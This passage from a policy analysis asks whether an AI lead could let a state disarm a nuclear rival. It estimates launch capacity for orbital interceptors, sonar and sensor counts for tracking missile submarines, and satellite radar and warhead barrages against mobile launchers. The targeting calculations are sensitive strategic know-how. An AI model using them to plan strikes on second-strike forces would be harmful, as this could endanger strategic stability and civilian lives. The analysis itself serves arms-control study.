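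GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the program was running late. The agency running it had overestimated the readiness of some critical technology, including the spacecraft itself, which contractors had to modify for missile tracking, creating unplanned work. The agency relied on each contractor's schedule and had none for the whole system, which made it hard to see how a delay in one batch would affect the rest. It also kept awarding contracts every two years regardless of how the earlier satellites performed.

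The first satellites with an operational role began launching in September 2025, a year late. One contractor's cost estimate for its share of them had grown by nearly $445 million, or 37 percent, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026).

Even a finished satellite may have to wait for a rocket. The Space Force had hoped to launch a new missile warning satellite into a much higher orbit in late 2025. RTX delivered the satellite's infrared sensor 13 months late, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). Lockheed Martin finished the satellite in January 2026, four months behind schedule. Breaking Defense later reported that the Space Force had set the launch for no earlier than October, at least nine months after the satellite was finished, because its launch schedule was too crowded.

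SpaceX launched 78 rockets in the first half of that year, so the country had enough of them. The shortage was in the military's own launch program, which assigns each mission to a certified rocket well in advance. The program expects about 85 launches in its next phase, which runs through 2031, while an interceptor constellation could need about that many every year.

### Why SpaceX is faster

SpaceX and the Space Development Agency each took about four years to launch their first satellites in quantity. SpaceX announced Starlink in January 2015 and launched its first large batch in May 2019. The agency signed contracts for its first operational satellites in February 2022 and began launching them three and a half years later. SpaceX then pulled ahead by making thousands of nearly identical satellites, while the agency ordered much smaller batches from several companies and changed the requirements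 each time.

Starlink satellites are also easier to build. They mainly relay radio signals, while a tracking satellite has to pick out a faint, moving source of heat against the warm Earth. In July 2026 the agency awarded $1.75 billion for 36 more tracking satellites, or about $49 million each, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidated Operational Metrics Reveal Unprecedented 2025 Falcon 9 Flight Cadence* (2026). SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink, had $2.7 billion in capital spending in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it had gone to the 1,589 satellites launched in those months, they would have cost only $1.7 million each.

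SpaceX's customers barely notice when one satellite fails, because others are overhead. In February 2022 a solar storm brought down up to 40 of the 49 satellites that SpaceX had just launched, and the company launched more. But a missile shield with many failed interceptors would have gaps, and its owner might not know where they were, because an interceptor does nothing until it fires.

SpaceX also controls the whole system. Its satellites pass data to each other by laser, and SpaceX makes the laser terminals itself, so the terminals only have to work with one another. The Space Development Agency buys terminals from several companies and has to make them compatible. It must then deliver the data securely to weapons that other parts of the military run, using ground systems and encryption devices that need government approval.

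An interceptor program would probably move at the pace of past military satellite programs until its first satellites worked, and at something closer to Starlink's pace after that. AI could shorten the first phase. If thinking takes 40 to 60 percent of the time, as seemed reasonable for the Next Generation Interceptor, AI ten times as fast as people would cut the agency's three and a half years to between 1.6 and 2.2 years. AI should also be good at maintaining a schedule for the whole system and checking contractors' claims about readiness. To match Starlink's output afterwards, the program would have to change the design less often, even though AI would make each new design easy to produce.

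The government could also hire SpaceX instead of imitating it. SpaceX reported more than $6 billion in contracts for Starshield, its satellite network for government customers. Most of the money comes from two Space Force contracts for communications and sensing satellites in low orbit.

### How long a first constellation would take

The Congressional Budget Office's design has 7,800 interceptors and needs almost 1,600 replacements a year. At 20 to 25 interceptors per launch, the replacements alone would take 64 to 80 launches a year. SpaceX launched its own payloads 61 times in the first half of 2026, a rate of 122 launches a year, so the replacements would use between half and two-thirds of those launches.

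Twenty to 25 per launch is probably too high for a Falcon 9, because interceptors are likely to be heavier than Starlink satellites. SpaceX's 61 launches carried about 15 metric tons each, or 26 satellites of about 570 kilograms. A Falcon 9 could carry only 17 of Wright's 855-kilogram interceptor satellites, so replacing 1,600 a year would take about 94 launches. Each rocket could carry only six of the 2,490-kilogram version, which allows time to decide whether to fire.

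SpaceX's prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), gives the Falcon 9 a capacity of about 23 metric tons, enough for 26 of the lighter interceptors. But the rocket can lift that much only if the booster burns the fuel it would otherwise save for landing, so SpaceX would have to build a new booster for every flight. Near-polar orbits like those in Wright's design also reduce how much the rocket can carry, because the Earth's rotation doesn't add to its speed.

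The table shows how long it would take to launch all 7,800 interceptors if rockets were the only limit. It assumes that a Falcon 9 carries 15 metric tons and a Starship carries 100, and that every Falcon 9 launch SpaceX now uses for its own satellites would carry interceptors instead.

| Weight of each satellite | Falcon 9, 122 launches a year | Starship, 20 flights a year | Starship, 100 flights a year |
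|---|---|---|---|
| 600 kg | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 6 months |
| 855 kg | 3.8 years | 3.4 years | 8 months |
| 2,490 kg | More than 10 years | Almost 10 years | 2 years |

If launching the constellation takes more than five years, it is never complete, because the first satellites fall out of orbit before the last ones arrive. The heaviest interceptor is therefore impractical unless Starship flies often.

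Using the Falcon 9 would also shrink Starlink. Its satellites last about five years too, so SpaceX has to launch roughly 1,900 a year to maintain its network of 9,600 working satellites. If the company gave up those launches for 2.6 years, about half the network would go out of service. Starlink's customers include the US military, which might need the network during the same crisis.

The Starship times of less than a year are also unrealistic, because the satellites would have to be built too quickly. Launching 7,800 satellites in eight months means launching them at a rate of 11,700 a year, almost four times as many as SpaceX launched in 2025. At the 2025 rate, building them would take about two and a half years. Adding the 1.6 to 2.2 years before the first launch gives a total of four to five years, near the long end of Pimpale's estimate for a breakout. Even that assumes an interceptor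 factory could match Starlink's 2025 output from its first day, whereas SpaceX needed more than five years after launching its first large batch to launch 7,800 Starlink satellites.

Pimpale's own constellation would take much longer to launch. If its 100,000 interceptors weighed one metric ton each, they would fill 1,000 Starship flights, which would take ten years at 100 flights a year. Each satellite would last only five years, so Starship would have to fly more than 200 times a year to complete the constellation before the first satellites needed replacing.

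### What would run out first

Sensors would probably run short before rockets. Every orbital interceptor needs an infrared seeker. Replacing 1,600 interceptors a year would take four times as many seekers as THAAD production is due to use in 2032, and launching all 7,800 in one year would take almost 20 times as many. The optics and detectors must also be good enough to find a missile and guide the interceptor into it at several kilometers per second.

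More design work by AI would help most with the sensor shortage. The sensor for the new missile warning satellite cost about $340 million more than planned, which GAO attributed to complex software and engineering problems. AI could write the software and design a seeker that uses fewer specialized parts. But factories would still have to grow the crystals for the detectors, polish the optics and test the finished sensors in vacuum chambers.

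Launch capacity would be the next limit. PitchBook estimates that 84 percent of Falcon booster flights used a previously flown booster, so SpaceX needs few new ones. However, every Falcon 9 flight uses up a new upper stage, and SpaceX already has to build one every two or three days. Starship avoids this if SpaceX can reuse both stages. AI could help find out why a catch failed or a heat shield wore out, but SpaceX would still have to fly the rocket to check the fix.

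Starship would also need more pads. In 2025 regulators approved up to 25 launches a year from Texas, so 100 flights a year would require sites in Florida as well. AI could speed up designs and permit applications, but it would save less time on construction. An explosion could also close a pad for months.

The military's launch office is short of people too. Officials told GAO that staff losses might prevent them from bringing in more launch companies in time. AI could do much of the office's work, which is largely planning, analysis and paperwork. If interceptors were urgent, the government could also launch them ahead of other payloads, but satellites like the one that waited for most of 2026 would wait even longer.

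Propellant is unlikely to be a national bottleneck. Each Starship launch uses roughly 5,000 metric tons of liquid oxygen and methane. One hundred launches would need a little over 100,000 metric tons of methane, which is less natural gas than the United States burns in two hours. SpaceX would need larger plants near the pads to purify and liquefy the gases, but those plants use ordinary industrial equipment.

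Orbital traffic would also be manageable with 7,800 interceptors. Starlink's 9,600 working satellites make up about 66 percent of all active satellites, so the interceptors would raise the world total by about half. Starlink satellites already avoid collisions automatically, and AI could improve the software that plans their maneuvers. At an altitude of 300 kilometers, air resistance removes most debris within weeks or months. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be about seven times the number of satellites active today, and if even a small share failed, thousands would be unable to steer out of the way.

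## Building a network to track submarines

The more of a rival's submarines an attacker can find before the first strike, the fewer interceptors it needs in orbit. Each submarine has a steel hull about 170 meters long and 13 meters wide, and moves at a few kilometers per hour somewhere in millions of square kilometers of sea. Seawater absorbs radio waves within meters and light within a few hundred meters, so navies search mainly with sound.

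### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller, and gives off no sound that would reveal the listener. The passive sonar equation shows when it works. Every term is in decibels (dB), a scale on which each 10 dB is a factor of ten in power:

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is one meter away. TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor. NL is the noise level of the sea around the sensor. AG, the array gain, is how much the signal improves relative to the noise when many hydrophones (underwater microphones) are combined to listen in one direction. DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the sonar reports a contact. The sonar detects the submarine when the source level, minus the transmission loss and the noise level,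 plus the array gain, reaches the detection threshold.

If sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the transmission loss in decibels is TL = 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in meters. As an invented example, suppose the source level is 140 dB, the noise level 70 dB, the array gain 20 dB and the detection threshold 10 dB. The sonar can then detect the submarine with a transmission loss of up to 80 dB, which gives a range of 10 kilometers. If the submarine is 20 dB quieter, the maximum loss falls to 60 dB and the range to 1 kilometer. Each sensor then covers a hundredth of the area, so covering the same sea takes about 100 times as many sensors.

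Real seas are less regular. Some deep water has a layer that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of kilometers, while shallow seabeds scatter and absorb it. Detection range also depends as much on background noise as on the submarine's own noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. By the equation above, that alone could change a sensor's range tenfold. Shipping has recently raised noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, by about 10 dB per decade. Warming will also change how sound travels underwater, according to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

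Chinese naval researchers have estimated how far away American sonar could detect a Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide exit to the Pacific. SOSUS in the table refers to the American network of seabed hydrophones.

| US sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large seabed array (SOSUS) | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

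Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the left-hand column is the relevant one. Stefanick adds that ranges are much shorter in shallow water.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the best low-frequency systems at 50 to 100 kilometers. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives the submarine time to turn away.

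### Magnetic, radar and laser search

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can detect this from about a kilometer away. Pimpale cites a Chinese superconducting sensor with a range of 6 kilometers. Because the distortion shrinks with the cube of distance, that sensor would have to be about 216 times as sensitive as one with a range of 1 kilometer. Stefanick notes that decoys could easily fool such a sensitive instrument. Even if they didn't, an aircraft that can detect submarines only within 6 kilometers would need to know roughly where to look.

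Pimpale considers satellites the most important tool because they could search a whole ocean without a rough location to start from. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images at night and through cloud. It cannot penetrate the water, but it might detect the faint pattern that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface. Commercial radar satellites can already make out details 25 centimeters across, but a slow, deep submarine may leave almost no trace on the surface. American and Soviet scientists began working on this problem in the 1970s. Stefanick cites a more recent Chinese simulation in which radar could identify a wake in good conditions, but was far less likely to do so if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. He found no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect a slow, deep submarine while keeping false alarms low.

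This also weakens Pimpale's suggestion that the United States could secretly turn Starlink into a radar network. Starlink satellites lack a transmitter powerful enough to illuminate the sea, and adding one would not make the wakes easier to see.

Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can detect objects underwater. Pimpale says it can find submarines within 200 meters of the surface and that China is developing a version that reaches 500 meters. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* traces the 200-meter figure to a US Navy program for finding mines from a helicopter, which flies far closer to the water than any satellite.

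The laser power needed rises steeply with depth. If very clear seawater removes about 3 percent of a beam per meter, it weakens the beam roughly 200,000 times on the way down to 200 meters and back. To get an equally strong reflection from 500 meters, the laser would have to be more than 80 million times as powerful. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need a laser of about 2 kilowatts just to hit a submarine with three pulses while passing overhead. The beam would also search only a narrow strip. Even if strips 100 meters apart were enough, one beam would need 165 days above the search area to cover 10 million square kilometers once.

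Clouds block lidar, and they cover 50 to 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. If the sky above each of five submarines were clear 35 percent of the time, independently, it would be clear above all five on about two days a year. Submarines close together would share weather, which would help the attacker, but they would also all have to be near the surface for lidar to detect them.

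Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything. Physicists recently used a target of only 3 kilograms to detect neutrinos from a power station's reactor, but the detector stood about 20 meters from the core. At 10 kilometers the stream would be 250,000 times thinner, and a submarine's reactor is much smaller than a power station's. Pimpale hopes quantum effects could compensate for the weaker signal, but says nobody knows whether this is physically possible.

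### How many sensors an ocean needs

That leaves underwater acoustic sensors as the main way to search. If each sensor detects everything within a radius r, the number needed to cover an area A is A / (πr²). Covering 10 million square kilometers takes about 32,000 sensors if the radius is 10 kilometers and about 350,000 if it is 3 kilometers. Overlapping the circles to close the gaps adds about 20 percent.

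| Change in signal relative to noise | Detection radius | Sensors for 10 million square km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB better | 32 km | 3,200 |
| 3 dB better | 14 km | 16,000 |
| No change | 10 km | 32,000 |
| 10 dB worse | 3.2 km | 320,000 |
| 20 dB worse | 1 km | 3.2 million |

Russian submarines probably patrol a total of about 3 million square kilometers, and so do Chinese submarines. Covering either country's patrol areas would take roughly 9,500 sensors if each had a detection radius of 10 kilometers, or 106,000 if the radius were 3 kilometers. A Chinese attacker would need even more sensors to track American submarines, which patrol tens of millions of square kilometers.

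The owner then has to keep the sensors running. If a battery lasted a year, crews would have to replace 88 sensors a day in a network of 32,000, and almost 1,000 a day in a network of 350,000. Drones use power much faster because they have to move. Stefanick cites a Chinese study in which a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour, which takes about 12 days. At 19 kilometers per hour, it would run out of energy in little more than a day. Pimpale suggests powering drones with small nuclear reactors, which might take a year or more to develop. Stefanick expects that making such a drone quiet would push its size and cost toward those of an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines.

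Sensors also have to report what they detect. Cables carry power and data, but someone has to lay them. Without a cable, a sensor must either send an antenna to the surface or signal through the water with sound, which is slow and might reveal the sensor. Stefanick considered a relay of drones in which each follows a submarine until its energy runs low and then signals the next one. With a communication range of 10 kilometers, which he thinks is generous, the relay would need about 100,000 drones waiting across 10 million square kilometers. Longer endurance would not reduce that number, which depends on how far the drones can signal.

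Moving searchers can cover more sea, but slowly. Stefanick imagines ten attack submarines hunting five missile submarines, each known to be somewhere in its own area of 600,000 square kilometers. The hunters travel at 10 kilometers per hour and detect everything within 10 kilometers. They have about a 10 percent chance of finding all five within 60 days, and a 77 percent chance within 180 days. By the same calculation, a 95 percent chance of finding all five within one day would require almost 2,900 hunters, and the US Navy has about 50 attack submarines.

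A large network also produces many false alarms. If each of 32,000 sensors made one decision a minute and wrongly reported a submarine once in a million decisions, the network would produce 46 false alarms a day. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses the real targets, and Stefanick points out that even unlimited computing power would not prevent this.

Many of the sensors would have to go in waters the rival defends. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, patrol areas near their own coasts that aircraft, ships and minefields can protect. Horowitz's congressional testimony, *China's Undersea Strategy* (2026), describes China's undersea build-up as arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Sensors are at risk even near friendly coasts. In 2021, Norway found that someone or something had cut the cables of its undersea surveillance network.

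### What AI could improve without new hardware

Navies already collect more sonar data than they can use. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the Royal United Services Institute, said in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but struggle to sort through the data. AI could help sort it as soon as the software is ready. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Advanced Undersea Systems and Technology* describes machine learning that tells cargo ships, tankers and tugs apart by sound. An AGI could also combine old sonar recordings with satellite images of ports and intercepted messages, and write better software for existing drones.

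In the sonar equation, better software mostly lowers the detection threshold or raises the array gain. A gain of 3 dB would halve the number of sensors needed, but canceling out the quieting in the earlier example would take 20 dB. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), a study of technologies that might expose submarines, finds that AI for passive sonar is the only one that improves detection, and calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". That judgment is based on today's AI. An AGI might find better methods, but Stefanick argues that random fluctuations in noise and in the path of the sound limit what any algorithm can recover.

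The existing hardware also limits what software can do. The best way to find a weak signal is to combine the raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is there. Underwater links can rarely carry that much data, so each sensor has to process its own data to detect submarines and send a short report, which loses information. Software also needs to be trained on realistic data. One company developing an AI system to detect submarines magnetically had working simulations and data processing but still had to fly the sensor over open water to record real measurements, according to an interview with AFCEA, a military technology association.

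### How long SOSUS and Orca took

SOSUS is the best precedent for a large listening network. In 1950, the US Navy hired AT&T's manufacturing arm to develop it. The Navy tested a full-size array off the Bahamas in 1952, opened the first operational station in 1954 and had stations on both coasts by the end of 1958. In 1966, it added a station in Iceland, close to the route Soviet submarines took into the Atlantic.

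The Navy was quick to open its first station in four years and cover two coasts in eight, but it had advantages that an attacker would lack today. It could adapt telephone cable technology and bring the cables ashore on friendly territory. Soviet submarines were also loud, so one array in deep water could detect them hundreds of kilometers away and a few dozen arrays could cover an ocean. A network of 32,000 sensors would require far more manufacturing.

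Orca, a large undersea drone that Boeing is building for the US Navy, is a less encouraging precedent. The program began in 2017 and built on a drone that Boeing already had. The Navy planned to have all five prototypes by the end of 2022, but received the first in September 2025, eight years after the program began. If thinking made up 40 to 60 percent of that time, the range estimated earlier for the Next Generation Interceptor, AI that thinks ten times as fast as people would have cut the eight years to between 3.7 and 5.1 years.

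Other developers have moved faster. In 2022, Anduril and the Australian navy agreed to develop a large drone called Ghost Shark. They had a prototype in 2024 and reached a production contract in 2025. But that contract was for dozens of drones, and searching one bastion within a day would require thousands.

Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could set up the necessary surveillance in two to four years, with satellites causing the longest delay. That may be realistic for the satellites, given how fast SpaceX launches them. But if satellites cannot find slow, deep submarines, the attacker has to wait for tens of thousands of underwater sensors, and four years looks too short to deploy them.

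### Following submarines from port

An attacker could avoid most of this construction by trailing each missile submarine from port. Few are at sea on a given day. Stefanick's search example assumes five Russian and five Chinese, and there may be fewer in peacetime. The ports are known, and submarines are visible to satellites when in port or on the surface. The United States already has the attack submarines to trail them, so it would not have to wait for a new fleet. Stefanick considers trailing from port the most plausible way to threaten missile submarines.

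The attacker can also choose when to strike. If it could track each of five submarines half the time, independently of the others, it would be tracking all five at once on about one day a month. With ten submarines, it would have to wait almost three years on average for such a day.

The difficulty is staying close to a quiet submarine without losing it or being heard. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009, which suggests how hard quiet submarines are to detect even at close range. During the Cold War, the US Navy relied on having much quieter submarines to track Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the follower has to maneuver to work out the distance. It also needs to be faster than its target while staying silent, and the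 target can lead it past sensors belonging to the target's own side.

Drones would add to the number of vessels available to follow submarines, but the drone in the Chinese study could run out of energy in little more than a day if the submarine sped up to 19 kilometers per hour. The submarine's extra noise might help another follower close enough to hear it. The attacker would also have to be sure that no submarine had left port unseen, which is harder at China's base on Hainan, where a tunnel can hide submarines from satellites.

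### Forecasts for the next 20 years

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond. He expects new technology to help the side protecting submarines more than the side hunting them, because sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain close to home. Sanchez also thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

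Other researchers are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned that submarines may be unable to counter the detection methods of the 2050s. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans may become transparent to sensors as early as the 2030s.

Stefanick's forecast assumes that sensors and data processing improve at a similar pace on both sides, and that drones become more capable over decades. It also assumes that a network spanning an ocean would be visible long before it worked, leaving time for countermeasures. When Winter-Levy cited the forecast on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, pointed out that it depends on progress being slow enough for an adversary to respond. Pimpale similarly objects that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

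A large AI lead would undermine the assumption of equal progress, but not the sensor counts, which follow from how sound spreads and how water absorbs light. A greater weakness in the forecast may be that Stefanick mostly asks whether an attacker could track submarines throughout a long crisis or war. A surprise attacker in peacetime would need to know their positions only once, for long enough to destroy them. That makes trailing from port a more serious threat than his 20-year figure suggests, especially to a country with only one or two submarines at sea.

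## Locating mobile missile launchers

Mobile launchers operate on land, where radar and cameras work, so they should be easier to find than submarines. The attacker would also need less new hardware. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already has more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can process. AI could analyze that data as soon as the software was ready, so locating mobile launchers may be the fastest part of a disarming strike to field. Pimpale considers it the part most likely to succeed technically.

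A surprise strike would need little searching, because it would catch the launchers in garrison. The attacker would have to search for them once they dispersed, which could happen during a crisis, or permanently if the rival came to fear for its submarines. An attacker's progress against submarines could therefore make the launchers harder to find.

### What old data can reveal

A dispersed launcher spends much of its time parked in a tunnel, under a bridge or netting, or in a hardened shelter. It drives short distances between these places, at night or under cloud if possible. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) describes how a search would work. In peacetime, analysts map the rival's garrisons, patrol routes and habits. During a war, wide-area sensors detect possible launchers, and higher-resolution sensors identify them.

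AI could do much of the peacetime work with data that governments already hold. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training image-recognition software. Pimpale adds that footage from civilian dashcams might show launchers on public roads.

Old data is most useful for finding fixed sites. If AI worked out that 100 launchers used the same 500 shelters, the attacker could target every shelter without knowing which ones were occupied. But launchers on the road, or in shelters the attacker had missed, would survive. The attacker would need data only minutes old to hit those.

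### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

If a satellite spots a launcher moving at 60 kilometers per hour and then loses it, after t hours the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(60t)² square kilometers. Tripling the time multiplies the area by nine, from about 314 square kilometers after 10 minutes to about 2,800 after 30.

The attacker could respond with a barrage, using enough warheads to destroy the launcher wherever it has gone. This takes fewer warheads if the launcher has to stay on a single road, because the attacker only has to cover that road in both directions. The table assumes that each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers, a plausible radius for a yield of about 100 kilotons.

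| Time since last seen | Area within reach | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads to cover one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 79 square km | 3 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 314 square km | 12 | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 square km | 45 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 square km | 100 | 10 |

The figures for whole areas are minimums, since the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, similarly estimate that a barrage would take several to a dozen warheads against a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could choose between roads or drive across country.

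Most road networks fall between the two extremes. Russia has roughly one kilometer of road for every 10 square kilometers of land. At that density, the 30-minute circle contains about 280 kilometers of road, which 47 warheads could cover. Doing this for 100 launchers would take 4,700 warheads, more than the roughly 3,700 in the US stockpile. Where roads are only a few kilometers apart, covering all of them takes about as many warheads as covering the whole circle.

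The time since the last sighting includes the attacking missile's flight time and the wait for someone to interpret the image. AI can shorten that wait. If analysts took an hour to recognize a launcher and the missile took 10 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in about 15,400 square kilometers. If AI recognized it in one minute, the area would shrink to about 380 square kilometers.

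Software cannot shorten the flight, and a 10-minute flight alone gives the launcher time to escape a single warhead. The attacker could send the missile the launcher's new position during the flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot maneuver once the missile has released them, about 10 minutes after launch. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker would need either a large barrage or new long-range missiles. The attacker would have to develop, test and produce new missiles, so it might learn to find launchers years before it could reliably hit them.

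A barrage also conflicts with Pimpale's hope of limiting deaths by using very small warheads. A 0.3-kiloton warhead could destroy a silo if it typically landed within 10 to 15 meters. But blast radius shrinks with the cube root of the yield, so the same warhead would destroy mobile launchers only within about 430 meters. Covering an area would take almost 50 times as many warheads.

### How many satellites continuous tracking requires

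Ordinary satellite cameras are not enough, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that satellites have both about 30 percent of the time over land. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 percent of the time.

Radar does not have these limits. Synthetic aperture radar makes detailed images of parked vehicles. Ground moving target indication (GMTI) picks out moving vehicles by a slight shift in the frequency of their echoes. That shift is hard to measure from a satellite moving at more than 7 kilometers per second, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars traveling as slowly as 8 kilometers per hour.

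In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied radar constellations for tracking mobile launchers. The most capable had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. Imaging an area 75 percent of the time, in enough detail to show objects a meter across, would have taken 88 satellites. Each additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion.

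In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, nuclear scientist Thomas MacDonald reached a similar figure. He designed satellite constellations, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and then calculated how many weapons an attacker would need to cover the remaining uncertainty about the launchers' locations. He estimated that tracking would take at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars.

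Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram models for $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that each one searches about a hundredth of the area that one of the budget office's satellites would have. Matching 88 large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, at a cost of $44 billion to $88 billion. Per square kilometer searched, the small satellites cost 50 to 100 percent as much as the large ones.

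A state with an AGI lead might do better by mass-producing the satellites. If the price fell by 90 percent, all 8,800 would cost less than $10 billion. By weight, they would fill about 50 Falcon 9 rockets, and SpaceX launches more than that in half a year.

The United States is already developing satellites to track moving ground targets, partly to replace the E-8 JSTARS radar aircraft. According to Pimpale, the first launches are planned for 2028. The government has not published the number of satellites or their resolution, but it wants persistent coverage. Pimpale expects China to have a similar network around the same time, and thinks either country could build one today without an AI lead. These plans give Russia and China years of warning about the satellites, but not about the software that will interpret the data, which is much harder to observe from outside.

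### The North Korean case

Lieber and Press tested how well existing sensors could watch North Korea's roads. They made a digital map of the road network, worked out which stretches the mountains would hide from a satellite at each position, and counted how often satellites passed close enough to be useful. They assumed that a radar satellite could detect moving trucks in a strip 150 kilometers wide. A strip centered on a garrison would cover all the roads within two hours' drive of it.

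On average, a passing satellite could see 90 percent of the country's roads, and each satellite made about 2.5 useful passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their 20 military and intelligence radar satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes.

Drones would fill some of the gaps. Four drones circling 80 kilometers outside North Korea could continuously watch 54 percent of its roads. Another four flying inside the country could check 84 percent if they had five minutes to get within 50 kilometers of a suspected launcher. Together, the two groups could cover 97 percent.

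These percentages measure the share of roads in view, and finding every launcher would be harder. The drones inside the country would also have to survive its air defenses. North Korea is also unusually easy to watch. China is about 80 times its size and Russia about 140 times, and aircraft outside their borders could not see far into either. Against those two, the attacker would rely mostly on satellites. Lieber and Press themselves expect countries with ample resources to be able to keep their forces survivable, although at considerable cost.

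### Hiding from satellites

A launcher moving at 60 kilometers per hour can drive 24 kilometers in the 24 minutes between satellite passes, so it could reach another shelter unseen if the shelters were close enough together. Lieber and Press think this leaves little margin for error, because the crew would need to know exactly when each satellite was due.

*Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimated how hard mobile missiles are to track because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate the launchers badly. A crew with a timetable of satellite passes can stay under cover whenever a satellite is overhead. The paper finds that simple changes like this are enough to keep mobile missiles survivable today.

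The timetable becomes less useful as the number of satellites grows, and eventually the launchers could hardly move without being seen. At the pass rate in the North Korean model, about 100 satellites would cut the average gap between passes to five minutes, and about 500 would cut it to one minute. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could also launch cheap dummy satellites, forcing the crews to hide from those too.

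Launchers could still move under cover. Pimpale, drawing on a later paper by MacDonald, describes roofing over a few hundred miles of remote road with metal mesh fine enough to block radar. Mesh doesn't block cameras, so the defender would add opaque fabric. The attacker could then try to detect engine exhaust with lasers in orbit, and the defender could respond by sealing the tunnels or switching to electric launchers. Pimpale thinks the defender could put up mesh, fabric and decoys within months, but that sealed tunnels would cost far more. The full set of protections would resemble the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

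Mesh and fabric hide a launcher but do not protect it from a blast. If each warhead destroyed everything along 6 kilometers of road, 80 warheads could destroy everything along 300 miles (about 480 kilometers) of covered road. If 20 launchers were hidden there, the attacker would need four warheads per launcher, as many as for a launcher last seen on a single road 10 minutes earlier. Covered roads would therefore protect launchers much better against an attacker with few warheads to spare than against one with thousands.

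MacDonald's thesis concluded that space radar was unlikely to make mobile missiles vulnerable in a way that would upset deterrence, because many countermeasures are cheap or already available. The thesis did not consider a rival with AGI. Better software could find launchers in lower-quality images and predict where they would go next, but it would still need some signal to get through whatever was hiding the launchers.

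### AI as a tool for deception

The side hiding the launchers can use AI too. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI may make war more confusing rather than more transparent. Understanding how a sensor network reaches its conclusions helps an engineer improve the network, but it can also help an enemy mislead it.

Satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals that each of them receives. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce decoy transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. They also think deploying hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one would be fairly simple and cheap.

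The defender can also make real launchers look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked from the outside like a common semi-truck. Hundreds of thousands of similar trucks were on Soviet roads. Suppose an attacker had to find 100 disguised launchers among 300,000 ordinary trucks, using software that flagged 99 percent of the launchers and only 0.1 percent of the ordinary trucks. It would flag about 99 launchers and 300 trucks, so three out of four detections would be false. If the errors were independent, the chance of detecting all 100 launchers would be only 37 percent.

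Good decoys would be worse for the attacker than ordinary trucks, because the defender would design them to fool the software. If each launcher had nine convincing decoys, a barrage would need ten times as many warheads. The defender may also hold back some of its tricks during peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software might first encounter them during the war.

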